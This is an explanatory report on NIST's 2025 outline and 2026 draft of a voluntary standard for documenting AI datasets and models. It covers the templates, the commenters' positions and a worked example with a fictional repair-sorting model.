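# NIST's 2025 outline for a standard on documenting AI datasets and models

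## What the outline is and why NIST wrote it

In September 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a plan for a standard on what organisations should tell the public about their AI datasets and models. A dataset here is a collection of examples for training or testing a model, and a model is the trained program. The 41-page plan, NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), centres on two templates, one for datasets and one for models, that list what to record, and it gives advice on how to record it. NIST opened the outline for comment on 12 September and asked for replies by 17 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation for proposed zero draft*.

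The outline is a plan for a draft standard and has no legal force. Most of it is nested bullet points that NIST meant to expand into full text later. NIST uses italic passages and boxes to explain its reasoning or ask reviewers for help. The definitions clause contains only a provisional definition of the word "field", and two of the four appendices contain only a request for suggestions. A full draft followed in July 2026.

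NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and works on measurement science, standards and technology. It is also the federal AI standards coordinator, working with other agencies and industry to identify missing standards. Standards developing organisations typically produce the standards, with interested experts working on a text until they reach consensus. NIST describes that process as rigorous and sometimes lengthy.

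The result is a voluntary consensus standard, which nobody has to follow unless a law or a contract requires it. A hospital, for instance, could write a documentation standard into its contract with a software supplier, who would then have to provide that kind of documentation. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the July 2026 draft, likewise states that even its requirements carry no regulatory intent.

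### The Zero Drafts pilot

The outline is part of a pilot project called AI Standards Zero Drafts. NIST first presented the idea at its AI symposium in September 2024, according to CADE's *NIST launches AI standards 'Zero Drafts' pilot project*, and launched the pilot on 25 March 2025. A zero draft is a preliminary draft of a standard. NIST makes it as thorough as it can with public input, then proposes it to a standards body.

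Two problems prompted the pilot, and NIST says it has heard about both repeatedly. AI standards have to come out quickly, without losing rigour, to meet urgent needs, keep governance frameworks from fragmenting and keep up with the technology. They also need input from people who do not usually take part in standards work, including those who use AI systems, study them or are affected by them. NIST considers the two problems especially hard to solve together, which is plausible because consensus tends to take longer when more people have to agree.

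The pilot's answer is to do much of the listening before the formal process begins, so that the standards body starts from a developed text. It has five steps:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks which ones to take first, how to scope them and what existing material to build on.
2. For each topic it selects, NIST publishes a concept paper or outline with a proposed direction.
3. After public comment, NIST writes an initial draft of the standard.
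4. NIST revises the draft through further rounds of comment.
5. NIST submits the result to a standards developing organisation as a proposal for a formal standard.

The 2025 outline is the second step. People could comment on it by email, in formats ranging from a marked-up copy to a letter. Organisations could also host listening sessions where people gave their views aloud. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards and guidelines group, also lists a coordination working group and the NIST AI consortium as sources of input.

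Commenting this way is much easier than joining a standards committee, but commenters don't get a vote. NIST states that zero drafts are ultimately its own proposals, and it expects them to change again during formal standardisation. The record on speed is mixed so far. The outline appeared less than six months after the launch, but the initial draft took another ten months, and formal standardisation had not yet begun when it came out.

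NIST offered four topics at the start, in a launch text that IEU Monitoring (2025) reprinted:

- documentation of system and data characteristics, for transparency among the parties that build and use AI;
- methods and metrics for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV);
- maps of the concepts and terms for AI system designs, processes and actors;
- technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarking.

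After receiving comments, NIST chose the first two, in part to avoid overlap with existing standards projects. It may return to the others if the project continues after the pilot. The companion text on TEVV came out first. NIST (2025) presented it as an overarching framework to help practitioners design tests for particular systems, and took comments on it until 12 September, the day the documentation outline appeared.

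### Datasheets and model cards

In its launch text, NIST described the documentation topic partly as the contents of "model, data, and/or system cards". That vocabulary goes back to two 2018 research proposals. The outline names neither, but many of its entries, such as out-of-scope uses and consent procedures, will be familiar to anyone who knows the proposals.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) is based on a practice in electronics, where manufacturers supply every component with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. An engineer choosing a capacitor can check whether its small imperfections matter in the circuit. People choosing a dataset had nothing comparable, even though flaws in the data can affect everything built on it. In a test the paper gives as an example, three commercial programs that classified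 faces by gender were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on up to a third of darker-skinned women.

The proposed datasheet is a list of questions in seven groups, which follow the life of a dataset:

- *Motivation*: why did someone create the dataset, who were they, and who paid?
- *Composition*: what does each entry represent, how many are there, what errors do they contain, and can a reader identify individuals from them?
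- *Collection process*: how, when and by whom were the data gathered, what did the collectors earn, and did the people in the data know and consent?
- *Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling*: what did the creators change, and did they keep the raw data?
- *Uses*: what has the dataset served for already, and for which tasks would it be unsuitable?
- *Distribution*: who may have the dataset, and under what licence or legal restrictions?
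- *Maintenance*: who looks after it, will they correct it, and what happens to old versions?

Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets for two audiences. People choosing a dataset would learn enough to choose well and avoid misusing it. Dataset creators would have to think about what they were doing, ideally before they collected any data, while they could still change their plans. For that reason, the paper discourages automated datasheets and words the questions so that a yes or no is not enough.

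The questions changed substantially over about a year of trials. Product teams at two large US technology companies tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when they were in their own section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them across the other stages. On advice from lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked instead for the underlying facts, which a creator can supply without making a legal judgment.

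Model cards do the same job for the trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany every released model, and presented the paper at a conference in 2019. They described it as a complement to datasheets. A card has nine sections:

- *Model details*: who developed the model, when, which version it is and what type;
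- *Intended use*: the uses and users the developers had in mind, and the uses they ruled out;
- *Factors*: the groups of people, instruments and surroundings across which performance may vary;
- *Metrics*: the measures of performance, and why the developers chose them;
- *Evaluation data*: the datasets behind the reported results;
- *Training data*: the same information for training, as far as the developers can give it;
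- *Quantitative analyses*: the results themselves;
- *Ethical considerations*;
- *Caveats and recommendations*.

Mitchell and colleagues' distinctive demand was for separate accuracy figures for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, because a single figure can hide that a model works well for most people but badly for some. To show why combinations matter, they cite a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired many white women as secretaries and many Black men for its factories. Because it hired many women and many Black people, the judges concluded that it could not be discriminating against Black women. Separate error rates for women and for Black people could similarly hide a high error rate for Black women.

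The proposal was much less strict about training data. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that developers might be unable to describe it in practice, and in that case asked for minimal information, such as how the data were distributed across the relevant groups. They also assured companies that a card need not reveal proprietary training techniques.

Both ideas caught on. Gebru and colleagues reported in a later version of their paper that Microsoft, Google and IBM were trying out datasheets in their product teams by January 2020. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations for each proposal and notes that Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models and datasets, has adopted model cards.

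### Why NIST wanted a common format

The two proposals succeeded without making documentation uniform, which neither was meant to do. Gebru and colleagues expected dataset creators to adapt the questions to their own field and routines, and wrote that no single form would fit everyone. Mitchell and colleagues also allowed developers to tailor the sections. Other groups created their own formats, including IBM's factsheets for AI services, Google's shorter data cards and a "nutrition label" for datasets.

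The older templates are also out of date. Model cards predate today's general-purpose models, and *EvalCards* (2025) notes that, as a result, the original template has no dedicated place for safety evaluations and risk assessments, though it does have a heading for ethical considerations. Developers who want to report such tests may well put them in different places.

NIST's case for a standard begins with the many existing analyses, guidelines and templates, which it describes as "not clearly aligned". If organisations recorded the same things in the same way, documentation would be easier to write, interpret and compare. A ready-made template would also help organisations that lack the means to devise their own. Amironesei and Dunietz report that many stakeholders, most notably in industry, expect a standard to reduce the time, effort and expertise needed to write and interpret documentation.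 NIST gives no figures to support this account of what it heard.

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) provides better evidence of how much dataset documentation leaves out. The date is that of the freely available copy; the study goes back to a 2023 conference. It covers 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four public repositories: Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. The researchers drew up a checklist of 39 pieces of information, most of them from *Datasheets for Datasets*. They then read each dataset's download page and marked every item as present, absent or not applicable.

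Very few of the datasets had even half of the items. The gaps also followed a pattern, as a selection from the checklist makes plain:

| Information | Share of datasets that had it |
|---|---|
| Tasks the dataset has already served, with results | 95% |
| Description of the entries | 92% |
| Licence and terms of use | 79% |
| Recommended uses | 62% |
| How the creators acquired the data | 53% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled the data | 39% |
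| Period of collection | 19% |
| Who funded the dataset | 6% |
| Consent of the people in the data (38 datasets about people) | 5% |
| Whether the data are confidential | 4% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Ethical review | 1% |
| Possible effects on the people in the data | 0% |
| What happens to older versions | 0% |

The pages usually explained what a dataset contained and how to use it. Only about half explained how the creators had acquired the data, and hardly any recorded whether the people in the data had consented or which uses were unsuitable. Gebru and colleagues had included questions on both topics partly to make creators think about them.

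Rondina and colleagues name several of the study's limits. Many popular datasets date from a time when few people thought about documentation, though the researchers reply that the owners could have updated the pages since and mostly had not. Reading by hand invites errors of interpretation. An item missing from the download page may appear in an accompanying research paper, but the study deliberately excluded those papers. The checklist records only whether an item is present, so a wrong answer counts as much as a right one. The figures do not cover models, and because the data come from 2023 or earlier, they are a poor guide to practice in September 2025.

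Which items were present depended heavily on the repository, which bears directly on the case for a shared template. All 25 datasets on OpenML and all 25 at UC Irvine stated their licence, compared with 48% on Hugging Face. Every UC Irvine dataset and 92% of those on Hugging Face had links to papers that used the dataset, but none on the other two sites did. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to the entry forms, because people tend to supply information when a site has a place for it.

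This supports NIST's belief that an agreed list of fields would change what organisations publish, but the effect may not extend to every field. An organisation can fill in a licence quickly, but describing consent and ethical review may require it to reconstruct what happened years earlier, and the answer may embarrass it. Gebru and colleagues had already warned that a datasheet takes time to write and can expose its publisher to legal risk, and an agreed list of fields would not remove either obstacle.

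## What the outline asks organisations to document

The outline discusses the cost and legal risk of documentation well before it presents the templates. In Clause 4, NIST describes what documentation can improve or harm, and in Clause 5 it gives advice on the documents and on producing them. An organisation should first decide what it wants documentation to achieve, then weigh the likely outcomes before deciding how much to publish and in what form.

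### Outcomes and qualities

NIST lists thirteen outcomes. Eight mainly concern the organisation that provides the dataset or model: the resources documentation uses, collaboration between teams, internal decision-making, release speed, upkeep of the dataset or model, accountability, the confidentiality of proprietary information, and legal obligations. The other five mainly concern outsiders: being able to judge whether a dataset or model suits a purpose, being able to find it and build on it, trust, the privacy of people in the data, and malicious use.

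NIST deliberately treats each effect of documentation as a scale rather than classing it as a benefit or a harm, partly because people disagree about which end is better. For example, good documentation makes a model easier for others to build on, which a research group might want and a company selling access might not. Superficial documentation is also hard to class as good or bad, since it may earn less trust than a thorough account but more than no documentation.

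Some outcomes of documentation come from writing it, even if nobody reads it. A team that writes down how its tests cover the intended uses may notice a use it forgot to test. Datasheets are based on the same idea.

The published record, which NIST calls a documentation artifact, should have eight qualities. Five are close to their everyday meaning: comprehensibility, informativeness, correctness, findability and maintainability. The other three need some explanation:

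- *Judiciousness* means publishing only what is useful to the public and appropriate to share. Private, proprietary or "legally compromising" information stays out.
- *Freshness* means that a record presented as current matches the latest version of the dataset or model. Older records can still be useful, so organisations may want to decide whether to keep them available and how to mark them.
- *Interoperability* means that records follow the same conventions for content, structure and format. Organisations should provide a version for people and a version for machines, although one file may serve both. Where the content is free text, a label can at least tell a program that a passage is about, say, intended use.

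A company could read the phrase "legally compromising" as advice to omit any fact that might help someone sue it, including facts a buyer would want to know. Amironesei and Dunietz changed the wording to the much narrower "legally impermissible" in the 2026 draft.

### Producing the record

NIST's main advice on process is to document throughout development rather than wait until the dataset or model is nearly complete. During design, a team can record where it plans to get its data. Later it replaces the plan with what it actually did, and adds test results and changes to the model. Early notes would make entries such as consent and ethical review much easier to fill in.

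NIST recommends that the people who collect the data, label them or choose the metrics each describe their own part, rather than leaving all the writing to one person. A staff member called a documentarian should coordinate the work, keep track of these accounts, ask for clarification and raise concerns. Managers should provide time, budget and recognition, for example by counting documentation in performance reviews. NIST also recommends internal guidelines, regular checks on whether the documentation meets its objectives, and feedback from readers, who might also help design the documentation.

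The documentation work has to stay manageable, because an organisation that takes on too much may end up with no usable documentation. A small developer may have nobody to spare as a documentarian. NIST therefore ties much of its advice to each organisation's objectives and resources.

### The four trade-offs

Informativeness conflicts with judiciousness when the same fact helps one person and harms another. NIST gives the example of a model that processes personal information. Someone deciding whether to use it would benefit from extensive details about the training data, but some of those details could reveal sensitive information about people in it. Test results can likewise help both a buyer and an attacker.

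Organisations should consider whether people consented to the use and sharing of their personal data, and should respect earlier agreements. Beyond that, NIST lets organisations decide what to disclose based on their "context and organizational objectives". This is reasonable for a text meant to cover every sector, but outsiders can't easily tell a company that is protecting people's privacy from one that is hiding an embarrassing source of data, because both can say they are being judicious.

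The remaining trade-offs are about effort. A more thorough record is harder to read, produce and keep up to date. Separate versions for experts and the general public would make reading easier but add still more work. Documenting throughout development tends to give better results but uses more staff time and complicates the workflow.

### The two templates

The dataset template has six fields and the model template has eight. NIST gave them matching names and structure where it could, so a single table can hold both:

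| Field | Dataset template | Model template |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Name, version, creators, contact, release date | Name, version, developer, owner, contact, release date, lineage |
| Intended use | Tasks, expected uses, limitations, out-of-scope uses, reason for creation | Applications, capabilities, users, limitations, out-of-scope uses |
| Usage rights and limitations | Licence, payments, rightsholders | Licence, payments, rightsholders |
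| Composition and provenance | Size, format, sources, sampling, consent, personal data, labelling, funding | No such field |
| Design | No such field | Algorithms, architecture, target metrics, input and output formats |
| Training | No such field | Datasets and their role, preprocessing, limitations of the data, training procedure |
| Evaluation | Data analysis, validation, risks and impacts | Datasets, metrics, results, robustness, performance limits, risks and impacts |
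| Maintenance | Distribution, storage, maintainer, versions, plan for retirement | Monitoring, updates, reports from use, incidents |
| Governance | No such field | Frameworks followed, explainability, documentation practices |

Under the outline, organisations should fill in every field, but within a field they "might provide information about any subset" of the listed items. A publisher could fill in the composition and provenance field with the number of entries and the file format, and omit the sources and the consent procedure. NIST kept the templates general so that they would include only what research and public comments clearly support. It suggests that a later standard could explain how to fill in each field, and it asked reviewers how strongly to word the recommendations in this one.

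Two appendices divide the fields into subfields, 51 for datasets and 40 for models. These are examples, with no recommendation attached, and they are much more specific:

- *Data sources*: where the data came from, whether they are publicly accessible and on which website, when the creators obtained them, and by what method, such as a licensing agreement or web scraping.
- *Consent*: the process for obtaining informed consent for any collection of data that people generated. A separate subfield covers whether the dataset includes personal or confidential information.
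- *Synthetic data*: the algorithms and software that generated any artificial examples, how the creators added them, and what portion of the dataset they make up.
- *Model lineage*: the earlier models from which this one derives, and the method. Examples are fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, and distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another.
- *Evaluation*: results overall and broken down, factors that limit performance, measures of uncertainty such as confidence intervals, and reliability under unfamiliar or hostile conditions.
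- *Risk and impact analyses*: the analyses themselves and the evidence for them, for datasets as well as models.

The last subfield gives developers a dedicated place for risk assessments, which the original model cards lacked. However, its one-sentence description names no particular risk. One developer could report tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, another could report tests for biased hiring advice, and both would have followed the instruction.

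The main model template mentions out-of-scope uses, but the expanded version in the appendices has no subfield for them, only a broader one for limitations. Without a dedicated subfield, some developers will probably not document these uses.

### How model and dataset records connect

A model's description has to include something about its data, but many models can share one dataset. To avoid repetition, NIST has the model's record point to the record of each dataset used in training or evaluation. If the developer changed a dataset before using it, the model's record gives new information, called overrides, only for the dataset fields that differ. For each training dataset, the developer also states its purpose and any quality problems that affect the model. Amironesei and Dunietz kept the override rule in the 2026 draft.

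To illustrate the rule, suppose that Fernhill, a fictional company, makes software for housing associations and wants a model that sorts tenants' repair requests into emergency, urgent and routine. It starts with Alder-8B, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. It fine-tunes the model on CityRepairs, a public dataset of 200,000 requests that one city has already sorted.

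Fernhill first removes 60,000 requests in languages other than English and 5,000 that contain phone numbers. It trains the model on 121,500 of the remaining 135,000 and keeps 13,500 for testing. The relevant part of its record might look like this:

| Subfield | Fernhill's entry |
|---|---|
| Model lineage | Alder-8B, version 2, by fine-tuning |
| Referenced dataset, for training | Link to the record of CityRepairs, version 3 |
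| Override: data size | 121,500 requests |
| Override: personal data | No phone numbers; some names may remain |
| Override: preprocessing | Removed 60,000 requests not in English and 5,000 with phone numbers |
| Training data role | Examples of the three levels of urgency |
| Limitations of training data | One city, English only |
| Limitations of the model | No evidence for other languages; less reliable on short requests |
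| Referenced dataset, for evaluation | Same link; override: 13,500 requests that Fernhill kept out of training |
| Quantitative analyses | 91% correct overall; 93% on 11,700 requests of ten words or more, 78% on 1,800 shorter ones |
| Evaluation metrics | Share of correct labels; 95% confidence interval from 90.5% to 91.5% |
| Risk and impact analyses | The model labelled 45 of 900 emergencies as routine, which could delay the repair of a gas leak |

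Fernhill doesn't have to describe the city's collection methods, licence or consent procedure, because the CityRepairs record should cover them. A housing association with many Polish-speaking tenants can see that Fernhill never tested the model on requests like theirs. For an association whose tenants mostly send short text messages, the breakdown by length is more useful than the overall figure.

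The arrangement depends on the quality of the dataset's record. If the city never described how it obtained consent, the record Fernhill links to won't include that information. Fernhill's overrides may also no longer make sense if the city rewrites its record for a new version of CityRepairs and doesn't keep the old one available. For training data with no record at all, NIST writes only that disclosure "might also be considered".

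The outline covers a model's lineage in less detail than its data. Fernhill has to name Alder-8B and the method, but the outline has no rule for linking to Alder-8B's own record and listing the differences. Yet Alder-8B would have learned most of what it learned before Fernhill modified it, from data that Fernhill may know little about. Readers interested in that data have to look for the Alder-8B record separately.

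On this point, existing practice is ahead of the outline. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a model card header in which the publisher names the base model. The site displays the base model on the new model's page, lets users search for other models derived from it, and determines whether the new model is, for example, a fine-tuned version or a merger of several models. Hugging Face also tells publishers to list the training datasets in the header. In Fernhill's case, that list would identify CityRepairs but would not show, as the overrides do, that Fernhill had dropped about a third of it.

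### What NIST left blank

NIST planned to include a full header, which is a small machine-readable record, in Appendix 3 and to follow a dataset's record from start to finish in Appendix 4. It left both appendices empty. It also left empty slots in the evaluation sections of the expanded templates for reviewers to propose further fields for testing.

The outline has no machine-readable template, which mainly affects interoperability. It sets the field names but not a file format, so two developers could follow it faithfully and still publish files that no single program can compare. It also has no worked example, so publishers have to guess how much detail is enough. Both were still missing in July 2026, when Amironesei and Dunietz asked reviewers what kinds of examples would help and whether to include complete records.

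### How existing model cards compare

Most model cards are much shorter than a completed expanded template would be. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers about two million models on Hugging Face and reports that 67% had a card, with a median length of 238 words. Filling in the template's 40 model subfields with just ten words each would take 400 words.

In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) compared such cards directly with the outline. They argue that templates fall behind because AI practice changes faster than committees can meet. They propose software that regularly compares a template with published cards, suggests changes to the template and scores individual cards against it. To test this, they spent almost 18 days downloading 1.58 million documentation files from Hugging Face, where they had counted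 2.3 million models in December 2025.

They first compared headings, counting a card as a match if at least one of its headings shared a quarter or more of its length with a heading in the template. Among 39 of the most downloaded or most liked models, 54% of cards matched the model template, compared with 35% among 92 more typical models with up to 100,000 downloads. The gap for the dataset template was slightly larger, 56% against 35%.

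This is a very low bar and allows some poor matches. In one example from Bajcsy and Keyrouz, a card's "Model Details" heading matched a template entry for a dataset's contact details and web address because both contain the word "Details". The percentages therefore show that many cards share hardly any headings with the outline, but not that the rest follow it.

In the second comparison, Bajcsy and Keyrouz tested whether people use models more when their cards are closer to the templates. They ranked the cards by how many of the templates' words each contained, and compared that order with the order of downloads. On a scale where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship, the typical models scored 0.33. A sample of 16 models from across the range of downloads scored 0.31, which could easily be chance in so small a group. The 21 most downloaded models scored −0.04. The researchers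 suggest that the developers of very popular models had all invested enough in documentation that other qualities decided which model people chose.

Even the weak relationship is not evidence that better documentation causes more downloads. Longer cards contain more of the templates' words regardless of quality, and well-funded developers can afford both good models and long cards. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of reuse, since some researchers may use the site to store their own work. Bajcsy and Keyrouz acknowledge that a proper test would be to run the models by following their cards.

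The paper also reports word counts of zero across all 1.58 million files for 28 template words, including "number" and "available". Of the 28, 25 contain the letter "b", which points to a mistake in cleaning the text. That mistake may have affected the correlations too.

The proposal to update templates from common practice also risks basing them partly on unfilled forms. The two most frequent words in the Hugging Face cards were "information" and "needed", probably because the site's blank card marks empty entries with "More Information Needed" and many publishers never replace the phrase. "Optional" and "mixed precision", which Bajcsy and Keyrouz treat as signs of what model developers care about, probably come from the same blank card. The researchers keep people in charge of any revision and say that nobody yet knows how to automate that step.

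## What commenters asked for and how the 2026 draft changed the proposal

NIST ranked its questions about the outline so that reviewers with little time could start with the most important. It first asked whether the templates balanced detail and flexibility well, and which parts should be required, recommended or only suggested. Standards bodies use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. NIST also offered reviewers softer wordings, such as "should consider".

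NIST told reviewers that their submissions would become part of the public record. In the 2026 draft, Amironesei and Dunietz credit "extensive stakeholder input" but don't say who asked for which change. If the draft matches what a letter asked for, that is therefore weak evidence that the letter had any influence.

### What the commenters wanted

The most critical letter came from the Business Software Alliance, a trade association for companies that sell software to other businesses, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Its *Comments on the National Institute of Standards and Technology’s Extended Outline* (2025) distinguish between regulators, companies that build on a dataset or model, and the general public. Regulators can protect confidential information by law, and business partners can sign non-disclosure agreements. Neither safeguard covers the public, and most people lack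 the technical background, so the association wanted the public to get a plain-language overview.

NIST had acknowledged in the outline that public documentation usually contains less information than customers or regulators receive. The association complained that the templates ignore this, because they list the same entries for every audience, including entries on how the creators processed and labelled their data. It saw little public benefit in disclosing such details and warned that some could help competitors or attackers.

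The association also wrote that the outline "necessarily requires" companies to disclose proprietary information. That is an overstatement, since the outline contains only recommendations and advises publishers to leave such information out. The concern makes more sense if customers or lawmakers later adopt the templates, since a company might then have to justify everything it left out. The association pointed to the EU, where developers of general-purpose models may describe private and licensed datasets in general terms, such as the type of data and the languages. The outline has no separate rule for private datasets.

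Dividing readers this way also overlooks people who understand technical detail but have no contract with the developer, such as academic researchers or a small company that wants to compare suppliers before signing with one.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which lobbies for American businesses, liked the outline better. It praised the treatment of different audiences, which the Business Software Alliance had criticised, and found the model template suitably flexible. But it asked for less prescriptive language and wanted NIST to drop the types of algorithm, the number of parameters, and the hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose before training. The 2026 draft still includes all three, but they are optional.

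The Chamber's most concrete worry was that a detailed account of training data could breach licences and contracts, or give other people grounds to sue. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) agree in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that disclosure carries this risk. Their example is AB 2013, a Californian law that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. A developer who complies may attract copyright or privacy claims, whereas the penalty for breaking the law is at most $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues therefore want penalties in proportion to the violation, while the Chamber wants the standard to focus more on models and less on datasets. A voluntary standard has no penalties, so a company with questionable data has even less reason to describe that data.

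Both business groups wanted NIST to build on existing schemes. The Business Software Alliance suggested mapping the standard to other requirements, such as those in California and the EU. The 2026 draft has a placeholder for an annex on related international AI standards but no mapping to either set of rules, so developers would have to work out which entries satisfy which law.

Other commenters asked for more help using the templates. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, wanted advice on what to document first, how to adapt the templates to an organisation's size and how often to update a record, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. CDT also wanted developers to disclose whether their test data overlap with their training data, because a model can score well on questions it was trained on. The 2026 draft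 adds an entry for the training stage at which the developer used each dataset, but none for overlap.

Early in 2026, NIST took part in a listening session with companies that advise Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) reports requests for plain-language examples, mock templates and trials outside the technology industry. Amironesei and Dunietz have since invited organisations to try the 2026 draft and report what they learn.

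### Whole systems and guardrails

CDT's main criticism was that NIST had left out AI systems, meaning models together with the software around them. CDT argued that many of the most significant risks come from how these components interact, so separate records of datasets and models would miss them.

NIST had considered including systems, and many commenters on its earlier plans had asked for this. It decided against it because system documentation involves too many additional questions, such as how several models work together, and because researchers and companies have too little experience with it. CDT replied that several research frameworks for documenting systems already exist. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), by two CDT researchers, analysed 37 proposals for documenting data, models, systems and methods, and 21 studies of how such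 proposals work in use.

Proposals alone aren't enough for a standard, which needs practices that many organisations can follow consistently. CDT and NIST also disagree less than the criticism suggests. CDT asked NIST to at least name system documentation as future work, and the outline had already called it "a natural future extension".

In the 2026 draft, Amironesei and Dunietz define a model narrowly, as its architecture and its parameters, which are the numbers set during training. This leaves out guardrail classifiers, separate programs that check a model's output and can block it. They chose the narrow definition because they found no principled way to include some of the surrounding components and exclude others, and they asked reviewers to suggest one.

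The exclusion matters most to people who want to judge a finished product. Fernhill's model for sorting repair requests, for example, labelled 45 of 900 emergencies as routine, or 5%. Suppose the product also has a rule that treats any message containing "gas" or "smoke" as an emergency, and this rule catches 30 of the 45. The product then misses 15 emergencies, or less than 2%. If the product instead cuts long messages short before they reach the model, it may miss more than 45. A housing association buying the product can't tell from the model's record which case applies.

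The narrow definition also means that a developer who trains a language model to refuse harmful requests can describe this in the training field, while one who uses a separate classifier to block answers to such requests has no field for it. The draft allows extra fields, so a developer could add one for guardrails, but readers couldn't rely on it being there or being in the same place each time.

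### How the 2026 draft works

Amironesei and Dunietz replaced the outline's advice to fill in every field with a base template that demands very little and optional profiles that can demand more. An organisation that wants to claim conformity, meaning that its record meets every "shall", would proceed as follows:

1. It takes the base template for a dataset or a model and fills in every required field. It should normally fill in the recommended fields too, but the record still conforms without them. Optional fields carry no expectation.
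2. It puts information in the right place. If the record contains test results, for instance, they have to be in the evaluation field, or that field has to refer to them. Irrelevant information has to stay out of the field.
3. If it has chosen a profile, it also meets the requirements of that profile.
4. It states whether the record conforms to the base template or to a specific profile.

A profile adapts a template to a setting, such as an industry, a type of model or a country. Anyone can write a profile, which can add fields, divide existing ones into subfields and make optional fields recommended or required, either always or under stated conditions. In the draft's example, a profile for medical datasets would probably require a privacy policy, while one for astronomical images would probably leave it optional.

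A profile cannot weaken the base template, but it can include instructions to omit certain information, which might suit a setting where details would help attackers. Partnership on AI welcomed profiles as a way for industries such as finance and healthcare to shape their own documentation.

Amironesei and Dunietz provide two default profiles, which they hope will suit many organisations. These have 64 subfields for datasets and 63 for models, compared with 51 and 40 in the outline's expanded templates. The additions for models include out-of-scope uses, tests by outside parties and consultation with people whom the model affects. The default profiles also raise the expectations for most of the main fields:

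| Field | Dataset, base template | Dataset, default profile | Model, base template | Model, default profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended in some cases | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights | Optional | Required in some cases | Optional | Required in some cases |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | Required | No such field | No such field |
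| Design | No such field | No such field | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | No such field | No such field | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Required in some cases | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance | Optional | Recommended in some cases | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

The base template for models has odd priorities. Its only recommended field is governance, which covers the policies and practices the developer followed. Information about how the developer trained the model and how well it performs is optional.

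The default profiles are stricter about datasets than about models. They require thirteen subfields for datasets and seven for models, counting those required only in some cases. If a dataset has a defined purpose, its creators must report how they checked that it suits that purpose, whereas the profile for models only recommends that developers report test results. If people have publicly traced harm to a dataset or to similar ones, a risk analysis is required, but for a model in the same situation it is only recommended.

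### A minimal record for Fernhill's model

Under the base template, Fernhill has to provide only enough information to identify its model, so the name "Fernhill Repair Sorter 1.0" would probably do.

The default profile asks for more, but much of what a housing association would want to know remains voluntary:

| Information | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to identify the model | Required | Required |
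| Short description | Optional | Required |
| Version number of the record | Optional | Required |
| Licence | Optional | Required, because customers use the model under Fernhill's terms |
| Fine-tuned from Alder-8B | Optional | Optional |
| Trained on CityRepairs | Optional | Recommended |
| Training data from one city and only in English | Optional | Optional |
| 91% correct overall | Optional | Recommended |
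| 78% correct on short requests | Optional | Recommended |
| Analysis of the risk from missed emergencies | Optional | Recommended if people have publicly traced harm to this model or similar ones |

If Fernhill has no plans to retire the model and its licence doesn't require attribution, a conforming record could read in full: "Fernhill Repair Sorter 1.0. Sorts tenants' repair requests by urgency. Record version 1. Licence terms", followed by a link. That is 15 words, compared with a median of 238 for model cards on Hugging Face.

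Fernhill could also report its 91% overall accuracy and omit the 78% on short requests, because reporting limitations is only recommended. A housing association might find this selective record more misleading than the 15-word one, which contains no performance claims.

The profile even gives Fernhill a small incentive not to disclose its training data. If Fernhill lists CityRepairs as a training dataset, it has to document CityRepairs under the stricter dataset profile or refer to a record that does, except for information it doesn't have or can't reveal. Leaving CityRepairs out avoids that work, and Fernhill's record still conforms.

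Some of the rules in this first draft are also unclear. The model profile requires version information in some cases, but its cross-references lead to the entry for a web address and to a subfield that doesn't exist. The version number and release date are only recommended.

### Stricter profiles and certification

Amironesei and Dunietz deliberately made the base templates permissive to suit every kind of organisation, dataset and model. Bajcsy and Keyrouz found no documentation file for 753,881 models on Hugging Face, about a third of the total. A low minimum has some merit, because a demanding one might deter the small developers who publish many of these models. But a 15-word record would do little to help anyone reuse a model.

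The main remedy is a stricter profile. A group of housing associations could write one that requires records to report accuracy by language and message length, the share of emergencies missed, and the name of the original model, and then buy only from suppliers whose records conform to it.

Certification is another remedy. Amironesei and Dunietz note that a conformity assessment scheme, the rules an assessor uses to check a record, can turn a profile's recommendations into requirements. A certifier could use the default profile unchanged and refuse a certificate to any developer whose record leaves out training and evaluation.

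Both remedies depend on someone with enough influence to make suppliers take part. Suppliers can also write profiles, and a new profile must comply with the base template but not the default profile. A group of suppliers could therefore write one that requires hardly more than a name and claim conformity to it. They would have to identify the profile in their claim, but that helps only buyers who look up what the profile requires.

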